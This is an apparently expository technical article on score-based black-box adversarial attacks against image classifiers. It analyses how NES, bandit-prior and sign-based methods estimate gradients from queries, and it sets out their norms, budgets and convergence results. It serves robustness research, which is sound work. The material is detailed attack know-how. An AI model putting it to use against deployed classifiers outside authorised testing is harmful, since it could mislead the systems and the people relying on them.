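# Bandit-based and sign-based black-box attacks on image classifiers

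## Attacking a classifier through its scores alone

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier put it in the wrong class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a well-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern changed each number in the image by only 0.007, but GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, labelled the result a gibbon. They could compute the pattern directly because they had the network and could differentiate through it. Attacks with that kind of access are called "white-box".

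A score-based black-box attack has no access to the classifier's gradient. The attacker submits altered images, reads the scores, and infers which small change most disrupts the classification. Each image submitted and scored counts as one query. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, built such an attack on bandit optimisation, a method that keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it after every few queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, introduced SignHunter, which searches only for the plus or minus sign of each entry of the gradient. Both attacks take their problem statement and most of their techniques from white-box work.

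Attacks differ in how much of the classifier's output the attacker can see. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), the first finite-difference attack on deep networks, considers an app or online service that accepts any image and returns confidence scores. The paper distinguishes this from a "no-box" case, in which the attacker cannot query the target at all. The label-only attack falls between the two, since the service returns only the predicted class.

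### Scores, loss and margin

Treat an image as a list x of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A 299 by 299 colour image has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 of these coordinates. In the usual set-up, which Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also adopt, the network computes one real number per class, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

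$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. An untargeted attack succeeds when the predicted class differs from the true class y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the predicted class is a class t that the attacker chose beforehand.

A loss condenses the scores into one number that is large when the classifier does badly. The standard choice is the cross-entropy, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y$. A developer trains the network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker adjusts the image to raise it. The relevant gradient is therefore $\nabla_x L$, which has d entries, each giving the rate at which the loss changes with one image coordinate.

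Many papers instead use the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) defines the attack as minimising this margin, with success once it turns negative. With two classes and a margin m computed from logits, the cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so increasing the loss is equivalent to decreasing the margin. With a thousand classes the two are no longer equivalent, since cross-entropy depends on every competing class and the margin only on the strongest, but both objectives still push the correct class down.

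The two differ more as tests of success. A negative margin proves a misclassification, but a high cross-entropy does not, because a correct class with probability 0.3 may still be the top class. The margin's reference class also has to stay fixed. Javeri and colleagues define their margin as the largest probability minus the second largest, whichever classes those are, so it can never be negative, and an attacker using it has to check the predicted label separately.

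For a targeted attack, the tester replaces y with t and lowers $L(x,t)$ instead of raising $L(x,y)$. Ilyas et al. and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly both tested only untargeted attacks, so their query counts don't directly estimate how many queries a targeted attack needs.

### How far the image may move

Without a limit on the change the task would be trivial, because anyone can replace a panda with a picture of a gibbon. The limit takes the form of a norm, a measure of the size of the change $\delta = x' - x$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general formula, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. At p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length, the l2 norm. As p grows without bound it tends to the largest single $|\delta_i|$, the l-infinity norm. With a perturbation radius ε, the attacker's problem becomes

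$$\max_{x'} \; L(x',y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The altered image must also remain a valid image, so attackers clip each coordinate to the permitted pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The attack can stop at the first misclassified image it finds inside the radius, without finding the true maximum.

The l-infinity ball is a cube in which each coordinate may move by up to ε, independently of the rest. At each of its $2^d$ corners, every coordinate has moved by exactly +ε or −ε. The l2 ball is round and limits the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes across the whole image.

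Some researchers look for the smallest change that fools the classifier instead of fixing the maximum size ε in advance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the changes found this way "optimized" perturbations and those found at a fixed ε "constrained" perturbations. Papers on optimized perturbations report distances, which cannot be compared directly with a failure rate at fixed ε (the share of attacked images for which the attack found nothing within its budget).

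A norm only roughly measures what people notice, and Chen and colleagues call the choice of similarity measure an open question. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends norm limits on the narrower ground that a classifier that breaks within ε will almost certainly break under looser rules too. A classifier that withstands every change within ε may still fail against a more realistic attacker.

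### The steepest step under each norm

Suppose for now that the gradient g is available. A small step s changes the loss by about the inner product $g \cdot s = \sum_i g_i s_i$. The best step of a given size maximizes this sum, and which step is best depends on how one measures size.

Under l2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g \cdot s \le \|g\|_2 \|s\|_2$, with equality only when s points the same way as g. The best unit step is therefore the normalised gradient $g/\|g\|_2$, and the loss rises by $\|g\|_2$ per unit of step.

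Under the l-infinity norm, a unit step can set each $s_i$ anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the others. Each term $g_i s_i$ reaches its maximum, $|g_i|$, at $s_i = +1$ when $g_i$ is positive and at $s_i = -1$ when it is negative. The best step is therefore the sign vector sign(g), which raises the loss by $\sum_i |g_i|$.

For a toy image with three coordinates and gradient (3, −1, 0.5), the best l2 step is (0.94, −0.31, 0.16), which moves most where the slope is steepest. The best l-infinity step is (+1, −1, +1). The third coordinate moves as far as the first, although its slope is six times smaller, because the l-infinity norm limits only the largest change to any coordinate. An attacker who knew every sign but no magnitudes could still take the best l-infinity step, and all sign-based attacks rely on this fact.

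Taking the sign step once, at full length, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

The fast gradient sign method comes from analysing a linear model. If the weights have average magnitude m over n inputs, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε, which is how an invisible pattern can overturn a confident prediction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives the targeted version, which has a minus sign and uses the target label t in place of y. The l2 version uses the normalised gradient, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient L2".

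A single-step attack uses only the slope at the starting point. The same survey reports that FGSM produced a top-1 error of roughly 63 to 69% on ImageNet for ε anywhere from 2 to 32 (on the 0–255 pixel scale). Making the radius sixteen times larger barely increased the error, as one would expect if a long straight step overshoots the region where the slope is still accurate.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repairs this by taking short steps and measuring the gradient afresh at each one. From the current image the attacker

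1. computes the gradient of the loss there,
2. converts it into the steepest unit step for the chosen norm,
3. moves by a small step size η along it,
4. projects the result back into the ball if it has left.

Under l-infinity, the projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Under l2, it shrinks any total change longer than ε to length ε. The name "projected gradient descent" puzzles newcomers because the loss goes up, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the method as descent on the negative loss.

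Following the formula in step 2 literally can give the wrong vector for l-infinity. Ilyas and colleagues write the step as a projection of the gradient onto the surface of the unit ball. For l2, this gives the normalised gradient. For l-infinity, a nearest-point projection of a small gradient would push only its largest coordinate out to the surface and leave the others almost unchanged. The vector they want, and name in the text, is the one with the largest inner product with the gradient, which is the sign vector.

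The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could in principle get stuck on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The runs ended at distinct maxima with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that other attacks relying on gradients alone will not find much better maxima. The evidence comes only from small images, but the conjecture explains why black-box attackers have mostly kept PGD and looked for a substitute for its gradient.

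### Measuring a slope with queries

The substitute comes from the definition of a derivative. The directional derivative of the loss along a vector v, written $D_v L(x)$, is the rate at which the loss changes as the image moves along v, and it equals the inner product of the gradient with v. Two queries approximate it:

$$D_v L(x) = \nabla_x L(x,y) \cdot v \;\approx\; \frac{L(x+\delta v,\,y) - L(x,\,y)}{\delta}$$

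Here δ is a single number, the finite-difference probe, not the whole change to the image as before. The tester computes both losses from the returned scores.

Choosing δ involves a compromise. The loss is not linear, so a large δ gives an average slope over the step instead of the slope at the starting point, with an error roughly proportional to δ. A small δ amplifies noise and rounding, because the formula divides any error in the scores by δ. An error of 0.0001 in the loss difference becomes an error of 0.01 in the slope at δ = 0.01, and 1 at δ = 0.0001. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that 8-bit images discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so if the target accepts only 8-bit files, a change of 0.001 to a coordinate will usually be rounded away before it reaches the classifier. The choice also depends on the length of v, because a given δ moves the image √d times as far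 along a sign vector as along a vector of length 1.

The obvious way to recover the gradient is to set v to each coordinate axis in turn. This takes d + 1 queries, one at x and one for each of the d coordinates, or 268,204 for a 299 by 299 colour image. Chen and colleagues considered a two-sided version, which queries at $x+\delta v$ and $x-\delta v$ to cancel the leading error from curvature and takes 2d = 536,406 queries. They put one query to a large network at tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Even at ten milliseconds, one two-sided gradient would take about an hour and a half, and a PGD attack needs a new gradient at every step.

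The query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed per image, is often 10,000. That is less than 4% of the queries needed for one coordinate-wise gradient on the large image, but it is enough for three full gradients on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, and twelve on MNIST, where d is 784. Apparent efficiency on small images therefore doesn't show that an attack can handle large ones.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries by updating a few coordinates at a time and searching in a lower-dimensional space, but Ilyas and colleagues still put the number the method needs on ImageNet in the hundreds of thousands. Later attacks do not probe along the coordinate axes. NES (natural evolution strategies), for example, probes along random directions and uses a rough estimate of the gradient.

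### What to fix before the first query

A tester should first find out what the classifier returns. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on Bayesian optimisation that uses black-box attacks as a test case, states that its attackers see the logits. Probabilities work nearly as well if the service returns all of them unrounded, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the corresponding probabilities. None of the methods described so far work if the service returns only the predicted class.

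The available scores limit which loss the attacker can use. Cross-entropy requires only the probability of the correct class, while the margin loss also requires the probability of the highest-scoring incorrect class.

Norm, radius and pixel scale need to be considered together, and most avoidable errors involve them. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found no standard practice for setting ε and borrowed their values from earlier papers. The table gives their settings. The last column, calculated from those settings, is the l2 radius divided by √d, which is how far each coordinate can move if all of them move equally.

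| Dataset | d | Pixel scale | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | l2 radius spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0–1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0–255 | 12 | 127 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0–1 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0097 |

The CIFAR-10 radius of 12 is on the 0–255 scale and equals about 0.047 on the 0–1 scale, slightly less than the 0.05 used for ImageNet. Confusing the two scales ruins a test, because a radius of 12 places no limit on changes to 0–1 images, while a radius of 0.05 allows changes of only a twentieth of a grey level to 0–255 images. Preprocessing can introduce a third scale. One grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004, on the 0–1 scale, but the 0.007 in the panda example corresponds to one grey level after GoogLeNet converts its input. The tester has to know whether ε applies before or after that conversion.

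The last column also shows that the tests under the two norms differ in difficulty. An attack that changes every coordinate by the same amount can change each one roughly a third as much under the l2 radius as under the l-infinity radius on MNIST, and about a fifth as much on the other two datasets.

Published query budgets vary. Ilyas and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image in their main experiments, as did Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, who cut this to 5,000 against two public challenge models. *GRAPE* uses budgets of 2,000 and 4,000 queries, and counts every pass through the network that returns logits.

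Finally, the tester should attack only images that the classifier already labels correctly. In a white-box comparison on 1,000 images per dataset, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly kept 987 for MNIST and 962 for CIFAR-10, but only 792 for ImageNet. If they had included the other 208 ImageNet images, an attack that changed nothing would have had a success rate of 20.8%.

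## How accurate the gradient estimate must be, and what random directions deliver

A budget of 10,000 queries is too small to estimate even one full gradient of a 299 by 299 colour image, so a black-box attacker has to work with a poor estimate. Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate the estimate must be by deliberately corrupting the gradient signs used in the fast gradient sign method. For each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, they computed the true gradient, kept the correct sign on a chosen share of the coordinates, and set the remaining signs at random. They then took a single step of ε = 0.05 in the resulting direction. When they kept the correct signs on a randomly selected 20% of the coordinates, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images.

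About 60% of all the signs were correct, because half of the coin tosses came out right in addition to the 20% set correctly. The effect on the loss is a better guide than the number of correct signs. To first order, a full sign step raises the loss by ε times the sum of all the $|g_i|$. On average, the 20% set correctly supply a fifth of that increase, and the coin tosses cancel out. The experiment therefore shows that a step with about a fifth of the full first-order effect is often sufficient.

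The 60% also somewhat overstates the attack's effect. It is a share of all 1,000 images, with no stated exclusion of those the network already misclassified. If about 21% were wrong beforehand, as in the ImageNet sample of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, the attack changed the outcome for about half of the rest. The missing signs may have added little, since single-step FGSM with every sign correct reached only 63 to 69% top-1 error in the survey, on other networks.

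*Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020) repeated the experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, counting only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Under l-infinity, correct signs on the 30% of coordinates with the largest slopes gave about 70% misclassification on all three datasets. Choosing the largest slopes helps because those coordinates contribute a disproportionately large part of $\sum_i |g_i|$. The top 30% would contribute 58% of the sum if the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, compared with 30% if they were all equal in size.

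Under l2, the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were much worse. Even with every sign correct, the single step failed on 32% of the CIFAR-10 images. The l2 radius for CIFAR-10 lets a sign step move each coordinate by only 2.3 grey levels, compared with 12 under l-infinity, so the "20% is enough" result does not necessarily hold for l2 attacks or smaller radii.

### The gradient estimation problem

Since a partly correct gradient will do, Ilyas and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let $g^*$ be the true gradient at the current image. Using a limited number of loss queries, find a vector $\hat g$ of length 1 that maximises

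$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g^{\,T} g^*\right],$$

where the average runs over the random choices the algorithm makes. Because $\hat g$ has length 1, the inner product equals the cosine similarity between the two vectors times the length of $g^*$. It is also the rate at which the loss rises along $\hat g$, which is what an l2 step needs. An l-infinity step uses the signs of the estimate, so there the objective is only a stand-in for the quantity that matters.

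Each finite-difference measurement gives the inner product of the gradient $g^*$ with a direction the attacker chose. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are $k$ such directions and the vector $y$ lists the measured slopes, then $Ag^* = y$, which is $k$ equations in $d$ unknowns. With $k = 100$ and $d = 268{,}203$, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements.

Compressive sensing, a well-known signal processing technique, recovers a long vector from few measurements when most of its entries are zero in some suitable basis. To look for such a basis, Ilyas and colleagues computed the gradients of an Inception v3 network for 5,000 ImageNet images. They measured how much of each gradient's squared length its largest components held in raw pixels, in wavelets, and in a basis fitted by principal component analysis. The gradients were not significantly sparse in any of the three. Another basis might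 reveal sparsity, but these are the natural candidates, and without sparsity the attacker needs a method that works for dense gradients.

### Natural evolution strategies

NES is a general method for optimising a function without derivatives. Ilyas and Engstrom, with two other co-authors, had already used it against image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). One gradient estimate takes three operations:

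1. Draw m random directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$, each with d independent entries from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each direction, query the loss at $x+\sigma u_i$ and at $x-\sigma u_i$, where σ is a small probe.
3. Multiply each direction by the slope measured along it, and average.

*Output Randomization* (2021) writes the result as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i .$$

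A random direction that leads uphill has a positive weight in the average, and one that leads downhill has a negative weight, which reverses it, so every term points slightly towards the gradient. For small σ, the bracket is close to $2\sigma\, u_i\cdot g$, so each term is about $(u_i\cdot g)\,u_i$, whose average over all possible directions is exactly g.

Querying on both sides of x is called paired or antithetic sampling. The simplest form of NES instead uses one query per direction and averages $L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i/\sigma$. This estimate is also correct on average, but if the loss at x is 1 and σ is 0.001, every term contains the random vector $1000\,u_i$, which is unrelated to the gradient and much larger than the part that depends on it. Paired sampling cancels this vector exactly.

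Pairing takes two queries per direction, so n queries yield only n/2 independent directions. The one-sided version instead subtracts the loss at the unaltered image. This removes the same component with one extra query in total, so m directions take m + 1 queries instead of 2m. Pairing also cancels the leading error from curvature. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved the same convergence rate for both versions in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*. The one-sided version is therefore the better choice when the scores are exact and the probe is small enough for curvature not to matter.

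A tester who switches between implementations needs to rescale the probe. A standard normal vector in 268,203 dimensions has a length of about 518, but Liu and colleagues draw directions of length 1. So a σ of 0.001 with normal vectors moves the image about as far as a probe of 0.5 with unit vectors.

### The √(k/d) rule

To see how closely the NES estimate points along the gradient $g$, we rescale the k random directions to vectors $a_1, \dots, a_k$ of length about 1. The slope along $a_i$ is $y_i = a_i\cdot g$, and the estimate is $\hat g = \sum_i y_i a_i$ up to a constant factor.

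The estimate's inner product with the gradient $g$ is $\sum_i y_i^2$, where $y_i$ is the component of $g$ along the $i$-th of $k$ random directions. The squared components of $g$ along any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to $\|g\|^2$. When the axes are oriented at random, each squared component has the same average, so each $y_i^2$ averages $\|g\|^2/d$ and the inner product averages $(k/d)\|g\|^2$.

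The length of $\hat g$ follows from Pythagoras. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so $\|\hat g\|^2$ is also about $\sum_i y_i^2$, or $(k/d)\|g\|^2$. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{(k/d)\,\|g\|^2}{\sqrt{k/d}\;\|g\|\cdot\|g\|} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} .$$

With 100 random directions on a 299 by 299 colour image, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is √(100/268,203), or about 0.019, which corresponds to an angle of 88.9 degrees. The same 100 directions give about 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.36 on MNIST. Cosine similarity grows with the square root of the number of directions, so doubling it takes four times as many, and reaching 0.5 on the large image would take about 67,000.

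Ilyas and colleagues gave NES 100 queries per step for l-infinity attacks on ImageNet and 10 for l2. If the 100 queries form 50 pairs, the similarity between the estimate and the gradient drops to 0.014. With k = 100 random directions, the signs of the estimate match those of the gradient on just under 51% of coordinates, compared with 60% in the noisy-FGSM experiment.

One such step is nearly useless, and the attack works only because it takes many. Suppose for simplicity that the gradient stays the same throughout, and that the attacker takes T steps of length h. The parts of the steps that point along the gradient add up, to $Th\sqrt{k/d}$. The remaining parts are unrelated from one step to the next and build up like a random walk, to about $h\sqrt{T}$. The total change then has a cosine similarity of about

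$$\sqrt{\frac{kT}{d}},$$

and kT is simply the number of directions tried over the whole attack. Spending 10,000 queries on one-sided differences gives about 0.19, and spending them on pairs gives 0.14. The first figure is close to the one-fifth strength at which noisy FGSM fooled most images.

In practice, it matters whether the tester uses the query budget for many rough steps or fewer careful ones, because the gradient changes as the image moves and clipping to the l-infinity ball discards some of the accumulated movement. The two choices are equivalent under the idealised rule, but the rule still explains why random directions can succeed within the usual ImageNet budget, but only with little margin.

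### ZO-signSGD

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the optimiser discards the magnitudes of a random-direction estimate and keeps only the signs. Their algorithm, ZO-signSGD, belongs to the zeroth-order methods, those that use function values but no derivatives. It draws q directions $u_j$ of length 1 and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{d\,\left[f(x+\mu u_j)-f(x)\right]}{\mu}\,u_j, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g),$$

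where f is the function to be lowered, μ the probe and η the step size. An attacker takes f to be an attack loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The factor d compensates for the unit length of the directions.

*signSGD* proposed the sign step for distributed training, so that machines training a network together could send each other one bit per coordinate instead of a full number. According to its analysis, whether signs or full gradients work better depends on how the l1 and l2 norms of the gradient, the gradient noise and the curvature compare, and dense gradients favour signs. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, its exact sign vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with it, so dropping the magnitudes changes the direction relatively little.

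Using only the signs of the gradient also limits the damage from noise, because a large error in one coordinate can at most flip that coordinate's sign. Liu and colleagues minimised $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ after adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the first coordinate of every gradient. Methods that kept magnitudes needed a small learning rate because of this noise, and they converged much more slowly than the sign-based methods.

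This robustness comes with weaker convergence guarantees. Liu and colleagues proved that ZO-signSGD needs √d times as many iterations as signSGD with true gradients, for a convergence rate of $O(\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{T})$ after T iterations. In the worst case, it converges only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point. That is acceptable for an attacker, since the attack stops at the first misclassified image.

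The order of averaging and taking the sign also matters. One variant takes the sign of each single-direction estimate, then a majority vote for each coordinate. Skewed noise can make this vote wrong. Suppose one coordinate's estimate is +1 nine times out of ten and −10 the tenth time. Its average is −0.1, but the vote comes out positive. Averaging before taking the sign gives the correct negative sign, given enough samples.

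For l-infinity attacks, ZO-signSGD is nearly the same algorithm as NES with PGD, because a PGD step under that norm already uses the sign of the gradient estimate. The NES baseline of Liu and colleagues also stepped along the sign. They attacked one image from each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ten queries per iteration for every method, and recorded when each method first fooled the classifier and the l2 size of the change at that point.

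| Method | MNIST: iterations | MNIST: l2 change | CIFAR-10: iterations | CIFAR-10: l2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD (keeps magnitudes) | 184 | 2.345 | 302 | 0.177 |
| ZO-signSGD | 103 | 2.381 | 250 | 0.208 |
| Sign of each estimate, then vote | 151 | 2.418 | 389 | 0.219 |
| NES with sign step | 227 | 2.488 | 363 | 0.235 |

Part of the gap between ZO-signSGD and NES comes from how they use queries. With ten queries, ZO-signSGD samples nine one-sided directions, while NES samples only five because it queries each direction twice. By the √(k/d) rule, nine directions give an estimate 1.34 times as well aligned with the gradient as five. That nearly accounts for NES taking 1.45 times as many iterations on CIFAR-10, but not for it taking 2.2 times as many on MNIST. The comparison with ZO-SGD is harder to interpret because all methods shared one learning rate, which produces steps of different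 lengths depending on whether a method keeps gradient magnitudes. The tests used only ten images per dataset, so none of these differences is strong evidence.

### Least squares and the claim of optimality

Nothing so far rules out a cleverer way of combining the same k measurements. The classical choice is minimum-norm least squares, which picks the shortest vector that reproduces every measured slope. With the directions as the rows of A, the two estimators are

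$$\hat g_{\text{NES}} = A^T y, \qquad \hat g_{\text{LSQ}} = A^T (AA^T)^{-1} y .$$

The least-squares estimate differs from the NES estimate only by the factor $(AA^T)^{-1}$, which corrects for overlap between directions. If two directions point partly the same way, NES counts the shared part twice, and this factor removes the double counting. When k is much smaller than d, the random directions hardly overlap, so $AA^T$ is close to the identity matrix and the correction has almost no effect. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that NES and least squares are essentially equivalent in this regime, and that NES shares the optimality of least squares.

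The conclusion is right, but the bound they prove for it is too weak to establish it. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − p, the inner product of the least-squares estimate with g exceeds that of the NES estimate by no more than $B\|g\|^2$. Up to a factor very close to 1 for large images,

$$B = 8\,\ell^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{2k}{d}},$$

where ℓ is the logarithm of 2(k + 1)/p. For d = 300,000 they evaluate the bound as $\tfrac54\|g\|^2$ at k = 100 and $\tfrac12\|g\|^2$ at k = 10, and describe the bound as non-vacuous.

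At k = 100 the theorem's bound is vacuous. The least-squares estimate is the projection of g onto the span of the k directions, so its inner product with g is the squared length of that projection and cannot exceed $\|g\|^2$. The NES inner product is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. Their difference therefore never exceeds $\|g\|^2$, even without the theorem. (With natural logarithms, the printed formula gives at least $2.5\|g\|^2$ for these values, which is weaker still.) At k = 10 the bound of $\tfrac12\|g\|^2$ does rule out some differences, but it is 15,000 times the average size of either inner product.

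Much of the slack comes from one line of the proof, which bounds the sum of k squared slopes by d times the largest, when k times is enough. Replacing d with k divides the bound by 3,000 at k = 100, to about $0.0004\|g\|^2$. This is still slightly more than the average value of each inner product, about $0.0003\|g\|^2$, so the tighter bound doesn't show that the two inner products are close.

A comparison of averages works better. The NES inner product averages $(k/d)\|g\|^2$, as derived above. So does the least-squares one, because a random k-dimensional space captures on average a fraction k/d of any vector's squared length. The two are equal in expectation for every k up to d. The problem as stated also asks for vectors of length 1, so cosine similarity is the fairer yardstick, and there the approximate values are

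$$\text{least squares: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}, \qquad \text{NES: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{d+k+1}} .$$

With k = 100 random directions in d = 268,203 dimensions, the least-squares and NES estimates differ by about 0.02% in their cosine similarity to the true gradient. On MNIST, with the same k, least squares reaches 0.357 and NES 0.336, a difference small enough to ignore in most tests. At k = d, least squares recovers the gradient exactly, while NES reaches only about 0.71. A tester who can make close to d queries per gradient should therefore solve the least-squares equations or use perpendicular directions, which have no overlap to correct.

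The claim that least squares is optimal rests on two results. Ilyas and colleagues show that it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator when there are as many measurements as unknowns and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. This result doesn't apply to an attack on ImageNet, where the number of measurements k is far below the number of unknowns d. No estimator can be unbiased there, because the measurements contain no information about the part of the gradient outside their span. For this case they cite an older theorem that minimum-norm least squares has the smallest variance among estimators that fit all the measurements exactly.

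A symmetry argument gives a more useful bound. Suppose the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction before the first query, and each query reveals the exact slope along one direction. After k queries, the attacker knows the gradient's component in the space probed so far, but the rest is equally likely to point in any direction orthogonal to that space. Adding anything outside the probed space makes the estimate longer without improving its expected inner product with the gradient. The best estimate is therefore the gradient's projection onto the probed space, and its expected cosine similarity with the gradient is at most √(k/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. Choosing each new direction based on earlier answers doesn't raise this limit, because those answers don't reveal the direction of the rest.

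### What prior knowledge is worth

Real gradients don't point in every direction with equal probability, and the ceiling falls with that assumption. Ilyas and colleagues therefore change the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g^{\,T} g^* \,\middle|\, I\right],$$

where I stands for whatever the attacker knows about the gradient before making the next query.

The √(k/d) rule can be used to estimate how many queries such knowledge saves. If an attacker already has a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient, matching it with random directions would take about 2,700 queries on a 299 by 299 image. An attacker who discards that vector at every step and starts again with 100 random directions, as NES does, gets a similarity of only 0.019. Keeping the vector and combining it optimally with 100 new measurements raises the similarity only to 0.102, so nearly all of it comes from the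 vector the attacker already had.

Knowledge can also shrink the search space. If the attacker draws directions from a subspace of dimension d′, and the gradient has a cosine similarity of s with its own projection onto that subspace, then k queries give about

$$s\sqrt{\frac{k}{d'}} .$$

Suppose the search is restricted to a d′-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, and let s be the length of the gradient's projection onto that subspace divided by the length of the full gradient. If d′ is one hundredth of d, the estimate improves tenfold when the subspace contains the whole gradient (s = 1) and fivefold when s is 0.5. Restricting the search helps whenever s is larger than √(d′/d), the value for a subspace chosen at random.

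Ilyas and colleagues found two patterns that help estimate the gradient. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, which provides a starting vector for the next estimate. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so the estimate can be restricted to a smaller subspace.

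## The bandit attack step by step

NES discards its gradient estimate after every step and searches all 268,203 coordinates of a 299 by 299 colour image as if they were unrelated. The bandit attack uses a time prior, meaning that it keeps its estimate, stored as a latent vector, from one step to the next. It can also use a data prior, called tiling, which gives each square block of pixels a single entry in that vector. With both priors, two queries are enough to correct the estimate before each change to the image.

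### How far gradients agree across steps and across pixels

To test the time prior, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. Successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The correlation was still significant with longer steps, up to an l2 length of 4.0. That length is most of the perturbation ball's l2 radius of 5, so even distant points inside the ball have related gradients.

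The 0.9 is the similarity between the true gradients before and after a step. An attacker never sees these gradients, but the figure indicates how much of an estimate's accuracy remains after the step. If the gradient turns in a direction unrelated to the estimate, an estimate with a similarity of 0.1 to the old gradient has a similarity of about 0.09 to the new one.

For its data prior, *Prior Convictions: Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Bandits and Priors* divided each gradient into square tiles and replaced every value with its tile's average, separately in each colour channel. Across 5,000 ImageNet images, the tiled gradient kept a relatively high cosine similarity to the original, even with large tiles.

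Huang, Huang and Zhang (2020), in *CorrAttack*, found both patterns using loss values alone. They divided an ImageNet image into 8-pixel blocks, raised and lowered each block by 0.05, and recorded the difference in a ResNet-50's loss. Neighbouring blocks tended to give similar differences. When they altered one block and measured again, the differences changed only near that block, which they attribute to convolutions combining nearby pixels. They show this for only one image, but they used a step as large as the l-infinity radius, and the slope at a point might be a poor predictor of the change in loss over a step that large.

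### When tiling pays

Let the tiles have side s, so the latent vector has d/s² entries instead of d. Let c be the cosine similarity between the tiled gradient and the true gradient.

The earlier rule for a search restricted to a subspace then applies, with d/s² dimensions and c as the gradient's similarity to its own projection. For q random directions it gives

$$\cos \approx c\,\sqrt{\frac{q s^2}{d}} = s\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}} .$$

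Tiling multiplies the expected cosine by sc, so it helps whenever sc exceeds 1. With tiles of side 6, which Ilyas and colleagues used on ImageNet, c must exceed 1/6. If c were 0.5, the expected cosine would triple, the same improvement as using nine times as many queries without tiles.

The break-even value, 1/s, is what c would be if the slopes inside a tile were independent with mean zero, because averaging s² of them would leave 1/s² of their squared length. Any tendency of neighbouring slopes to agree raises c above this value.

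The formula holds only while q is far smaller than the number of tiles. Tiles of side 6 divide the image into about 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 entries, far more than 100 directions can cover. Tiles of side 50 leave only 108 entries, which 100 directions nearly cover. Beyond that point, more queries cannot raise the similarity above c. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) point out in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* that restricting the search to a subspace rules out convergence to the true optimum. This matters mainly to someone looking for the highest loss inside the ball.

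For a fixed gradient, searching every coordinate works better than tiling once q exceeds c²d. At c = 0.5, this threshold is 67,000 directions on the large image, well beyond the usual budget, but only 768 on CIFAR-10. Under the l-infinity norm, the cosine is again a proxy for how much of $\sum_i |g_i|$ remains when all the pixels in a tile must move the same way.

### Gradient estimation as a bandit game

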